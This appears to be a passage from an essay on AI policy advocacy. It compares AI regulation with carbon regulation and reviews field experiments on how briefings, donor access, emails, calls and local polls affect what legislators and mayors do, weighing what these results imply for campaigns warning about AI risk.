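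The risk from AI is also much harder to measure. Scientists have recorded carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, a tonne of it has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the Charney panel could estimate how much warming a given amount would cause. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computation used in training. Regulators can count it, but nobody can say how much doubling it raises the chance that people lose control of AI. An expert body on AI therefore cannot yet give ministers a figure to write into law, like the 80% cut in emissions. This may be why the American state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

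AI is easier to regulate than carbon emissions because fewer companies are involved. Almost every household and business in the world causes some carbon dioxide emissions. The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 include most of the leading Western AI developers and the main supplier of their chips. Several of them also say publicly that their products could be dangerous, which Exxon did not do. A government that decided on a binding rule would have few firms to inspect. But the heads of these companies can also reach a president easily, as the phone calls about Trump's order in May 2026 suggest.

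## What field experiments show about access and public pressure

When a decision involves many officials, researchers can test whether contact affects what they do. They choose at random which officials get a meeting request, a briefing or a call from a voter, and compare them with the rest. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so any large difference in what they do afterwards probably comes from the contact. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, since nobody can observe 1977 without Frank Press's memo to Carter or 2019 without the climate protests. But the experiments concern small decisions, such as whether to sign on to a bill about veterans.

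Most results below are in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of 10 points. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far it typically differs from the true effect by chance. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so an estimated gain of 4 points with a standard error of 3 could easily be due to chance.

### Who gets the meeting

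Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether money helps people get access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the US House of Representatives to sign on as cosponsors of a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 offices, all of one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. A third of the emails, chosen at random by the researchers, called the attendees "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents".

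Labeling a group as donors rather than constituents made little difference to whether a meeting took place. Offices agreed to meet 48% of the donor groups and 43% of the constituent groups, a gap that chance could easily explain. (The article's text mistakenly gives these shares as 52% and 57%, which are the shares of offices that held no meeting.) The label had a large effect on who attended, however. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met 8 of the 64 donor groups (12.5%) but only 3 of the 127 constituent groups (2.4%). A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

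The meetings may have achieved nothing. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman thought nine was too few to draw conclusions about influence. They also could not tell why the label worked. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

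The emails didn't say that anyone had given money to the legislator, and they differed by only a few words. A wealthy founder who has made large donations probably gets a bigger advantage. That would help explain how Musk and Altman reached senior officials so easily, but money is not the only way to get access. ControlAI got most of its meetings with British legislators by writing to people it didn't know.

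### A briefing for Brazilian mayors

The strongest experimental evidence that private information can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor described trials from several countries in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes on time. She showed the mayors a sample letter and gave them a short printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

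Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the uninvited group, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so if those who stayed away learned nothing, inviting mayors raised adoption by about 4 points on average.

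Local tax officials, who had not been at the convention, also ended up with more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, apparently because the mayors had passed the information on. Mayors who could not run for re-election seemed about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so wanting votes probably doesn't explain the result, though the sample was too small to be sure. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that the session simply reminded mayors that such letters existed. A recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

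In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 764 municipal officials to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and then showed many of them the result of a real trial. On average the officials moved their guesses towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave large trials more weight than small ones, but the difference was too small. A trial in Colombia was about 11 times as large as one in Jamaica and, on the researchers' assumptions, deserved about 11 times the weight, but the officials gave it less than twice the weight. Officials who respond so weakly to the amount of evidence may also have trouble telling a well-supported warning about AI from one that is merely stated with confidence.

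### Briefings and lobbying in state legislatures

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested briefings on 76 members of the lower house in an unnamed American state. The legislature was considering 16 bills on veterans. A staff member of the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus privately briefed each legislator on four of the bills, which Zelizer selected at random. The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed it.

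Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that the staffer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between members and between bills, Zelizer estimated the gain at 5 percentage points, which is large compared with the 8.1% rate for the other bills. The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to support the bill's sponsor and had little effect on those who seldom agreed with the sponsor. Such briefings seem better at getting likely supporters to commit than at converting opponents.

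One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which some members learned about from the briefing. The sponsor later corrected the bill, but those members were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled this bill out only afterwards, so the result is less reliable than the main one. Still, it suggests that officials can remember a flaw after it is fixed, which is a risk for anyone who takes a half-finished proposal to a minister.

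The following year he ran the experiment again and looked at members who had not been briefed but shared an office with someone the staffer had briefed. They also became more likely to cosponsor the bill, and the effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing.

Like governments facing AI before 2020, the state's legislators had few other sources of information on veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on the subject. A briefing probably adds less when many lobbyists and specialists already work on an issue.

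Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, returned to the same legislature in 2016 to test whether it mattered who gave the briefing. They had a caucus staffer and an outside advocate present the same information to different members, chosen at random. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. He met 22 of the 24 members on his list, and their support for the bills fell by 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). A gain as large as the earlier study's 5 points is therefore unlikely.

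The staffer's briefings raised support by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust information from their own staff and are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. Their evidence for this is weak, because the staffer's result could be due to chance. So could the 5.2-point gap between the staffer and the advocate, which has a standard error of about 3.7 if the two estimates are independent. The conclusion is more believable because a caucus staffer had succeeded the year before, and because it fits what Meyer and his co-authors found about credible insiders.

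Their other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature, with about 200 members in each. A college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association emailed members research on student aid and building grants, and asked them to support the spending on Twitter. The effects on posting were −1.4, −0.9 and 0.0 percentage points. In the last experiment, no member in either group posted the message, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. The experiments also relied on emails and Twitter posts, which are poor substitutes for conversations and votes.

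Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived after others had already written the bills. Lobbying may matter more while people are still deciding what goes into a text. RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order and the campaigners' work on California's SB 1047 belong to that stage, which these experiments did not test. Camp and colleagues also cite a study by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but did not work when the lobbyist made the same pitch in the capitol building.

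### Emails, calls and polls

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested public pressure by studying, with their permission, coalitions that were already urging citizens to contact their legislators about bills in New Hampshire and Michigan, according to MSUToday (2023). The New Hampshire bill concerned smoke-free workplaces. Supporters emailed a random selection of legislators, who got about three messages each on average. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, his 2009 article on the experiment, reported that the emails raised votes for the bill by 20 points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of this research.

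Three emails may have had such a large effect because each of the 400 members of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,300 people. A member of the US House represents about 760,000. Emails from the same share of constituents would number roughly 700, and the office would probably still treat them as routine. ControlAI's mass emails to British legislators likewise produced very few signatures.

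In Michigan, constituents phoned legislators, again chosen at random, about a bill against bullying in schools (Bergan and Cole, 2015, *Call Your Legislator*). Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, put the gain at 11 to 12 points for legislators who got at least one call. After the New Hampshire experiment, he had suggested that calls might work better than emails (quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). The estimate for calls was smaller than the one for emails, but the states and bills were different, so this does not show that emails work better.

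The calls had about the same effect in safe and competitive districts. If legislators had been responding only to fear of losing their seats, the calls would probably have mattered most where the last election was close. Legislators may instead have treated a call as information about their constituents' views, or as a reminder that someone was watching the vote.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested whether legislators want this kind of news. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

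Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, objected that the analysis ignored the possibility that legislators told one another what they had learned. The experience of the officemates in Zelizer's study makes that quite likely. If it happened, some legislators who got no letter had the information anyway, and a simple comparison of the two groups could misstate the size of the effect.

The New Mexico experiment combined elements of both routes, because the researchers wrote to legislators privately to report public opinion. Campaigners on AI usually quote national polls, from which a legislator can learn little about the voters in one district. On this evidence, a local survey that arrives shortly before a vote could be more useful than another national one, if the voters have a definite view. Most people would find it harder to form an opinion about a compute threshold than New Mexicans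 did about a spending plan.

### The experiment on AI policy

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States in late 2021. Some offices got a story, some got expert information and some got only background on the organisation. The researchers measured engagement with the message by clicks on links, according to an extract from their own account in The Living Library.

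Emails containing stories interested legislators as much as emails containing expert information, which surprised the researchers. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that emails about ethical harm attracted as much interest as emails about economic competitiveness, in both parties. This seems to conflict with Daniel Schiff's study of Twitter, in which Congress followed the public only on the economics of AI. The two results are compatible if legislators are willing to read emails about ethics but don't feel pressed to speak about ethics when the public does.

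The stories' success also fits how Clinton and Bush reacted to frightening books about epidemics. But a click takes only a second, a junior aide may have made it, and the person clicking may have rejected the argument. The emails, sent a year before ChatGPT's release, presented AI as a matter of competitiveness or ethical harm, so the experiment did not test the warning that people could lose control of AI. It shows that a story can get a legislative office to look at a message about AI, but not that it can win a vote.

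### Ten adoptions against twelve votes

| Outcome | Study | Officials | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Kalla and Broockman | 191 US House offices | Donors and constituents asking for a meeting | 12.5% against 2.4% met the member or chief of staff |
| Attention | Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 state legislative offices | Stories and expert information about AI | Similar engagement |
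| Stated support | Zelizer | 76 state legislators | A staffer's briefing and none | +5 points |
| Stated support | Camp and colleagues | 81 state legislators | An advocate's briefing and none | −1.2 points, no clear effect |
| Stated support | Camp and colleagues | 81 state legislators | A staffer's briefing and none | +4 points, no clear effect |
| Stated support | Camp and colleagues | About 200 state legislators, three times | Lobbyists' emailed research and none | −1.4 to 0 points, no clear effect |
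| Votes | Zelizer | 76 state legislators, one bill | A briefing that pointed out an error and none | −17 points |
| Votes | Bergan, 2009 | New Hampshire legislators | About three emails and none | +20 points |
| Votes | Bergan and Cole | Michigan legislators | Constituents' calls and none | +12 points |
| Votes | Butler and Nickerson | New Mexico legislators | A local poll and none | More votes in line with the district |
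| Adoption | Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Attending a research session and not attending | +10 points |

If 100 Brazilian mayors attend the session on reminder letters, about 10 more of their towns send letters, on top of the 32 or so that would have done so anyway. If constituents telephone 100 Michigan legislators, about 12 more of them vote for the bill. Public pressure therefore seems to have a slightly larger effect. The gap is wider if one counts all the mayors who were invited to the session, since about 4 more towns send letters for every 100 mayors invited.

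This comparison does not show that public pressure works better. The uncertainty in the Brazilian figure alone, from about zero to 21, is much larger than the gap. The outcomes also differ, because each extra adoption is a new policy in one town, whereas extra votes change the law only when the result is close. In a chamber of 100 where a bill needs 51 votes, 12 more would pass a bill that had 45 supporters but not one that had 30, and a bill that had 60 would have passed anyway.

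The two methods also need different resources and suit different issues. The mayors' session needed an instructor and a place at a convention, while the calls needed volunteers in many districts. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend hardly anyone, so a mayor who believes they work has little reason to hesitate. Results vary as much within one method as between the two. Private briefings on the same kind of bill gained 5 points in one study and nothing in another, apparently because a different person gave them.

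### From mayors to presidents

Brazilian mayors are directly elected and can decide a good deal on their own, which makes them somewhat like presidents. But the average town in the study had about 21,000 people, and its mayor had few specialists to consult. Obama had a science office that could hold workshops and write a report when he heard about superintelligence, so one conversation was likely to add less to what he knew.

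An average over hundreds of mayors also reveals little about a single leader. Assuming the session put nobody off, about 32 of every 42 mayors who attended it and adopted the letters would have adopted them anyway. So even when a briefing works, the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is only about one in four. Anyone who says that a talk with a president led to a policy has the same problem, and usually has no comparison group to estimate that chance.

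The lack of a ready remedy is perhaps a bigger obstacle. Hjort and his co-authors gave mayors trial results and a letter they could copy, but nobody who warned about AI in 2015 had anything comparable. The experiments also don't show how officials respond to a danger that has not yet occurred. Officials might be easier to persuade because they have no settled opinion to defend, or harder because they have nothing to check the warning against.

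The results apply more directly to the American states, which have passed the binding laws on frontier AI. But the bills in Zelizer's experiment faced less opposition than California's SB 1047. Six of them reached the floor, and only one drew any votes against it. Companies strongly opposed SB 1047, and California's legislators work full-time with large staffs, so a private briefing or a few dozen calls would probably have swayed fewer legislators there than in the experiments.

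Both routes may also work in ways that these experiments cannot measure. Like the study of British school strikes, they would not detect a change in the national mood that affected every legislator at once, or the effect of a private warning that took many years to matter. The Brazilian researchers measured the result within two years, whereas eight years passed between Musk's reported meeting with Obama and the summit at Bletchley Park.
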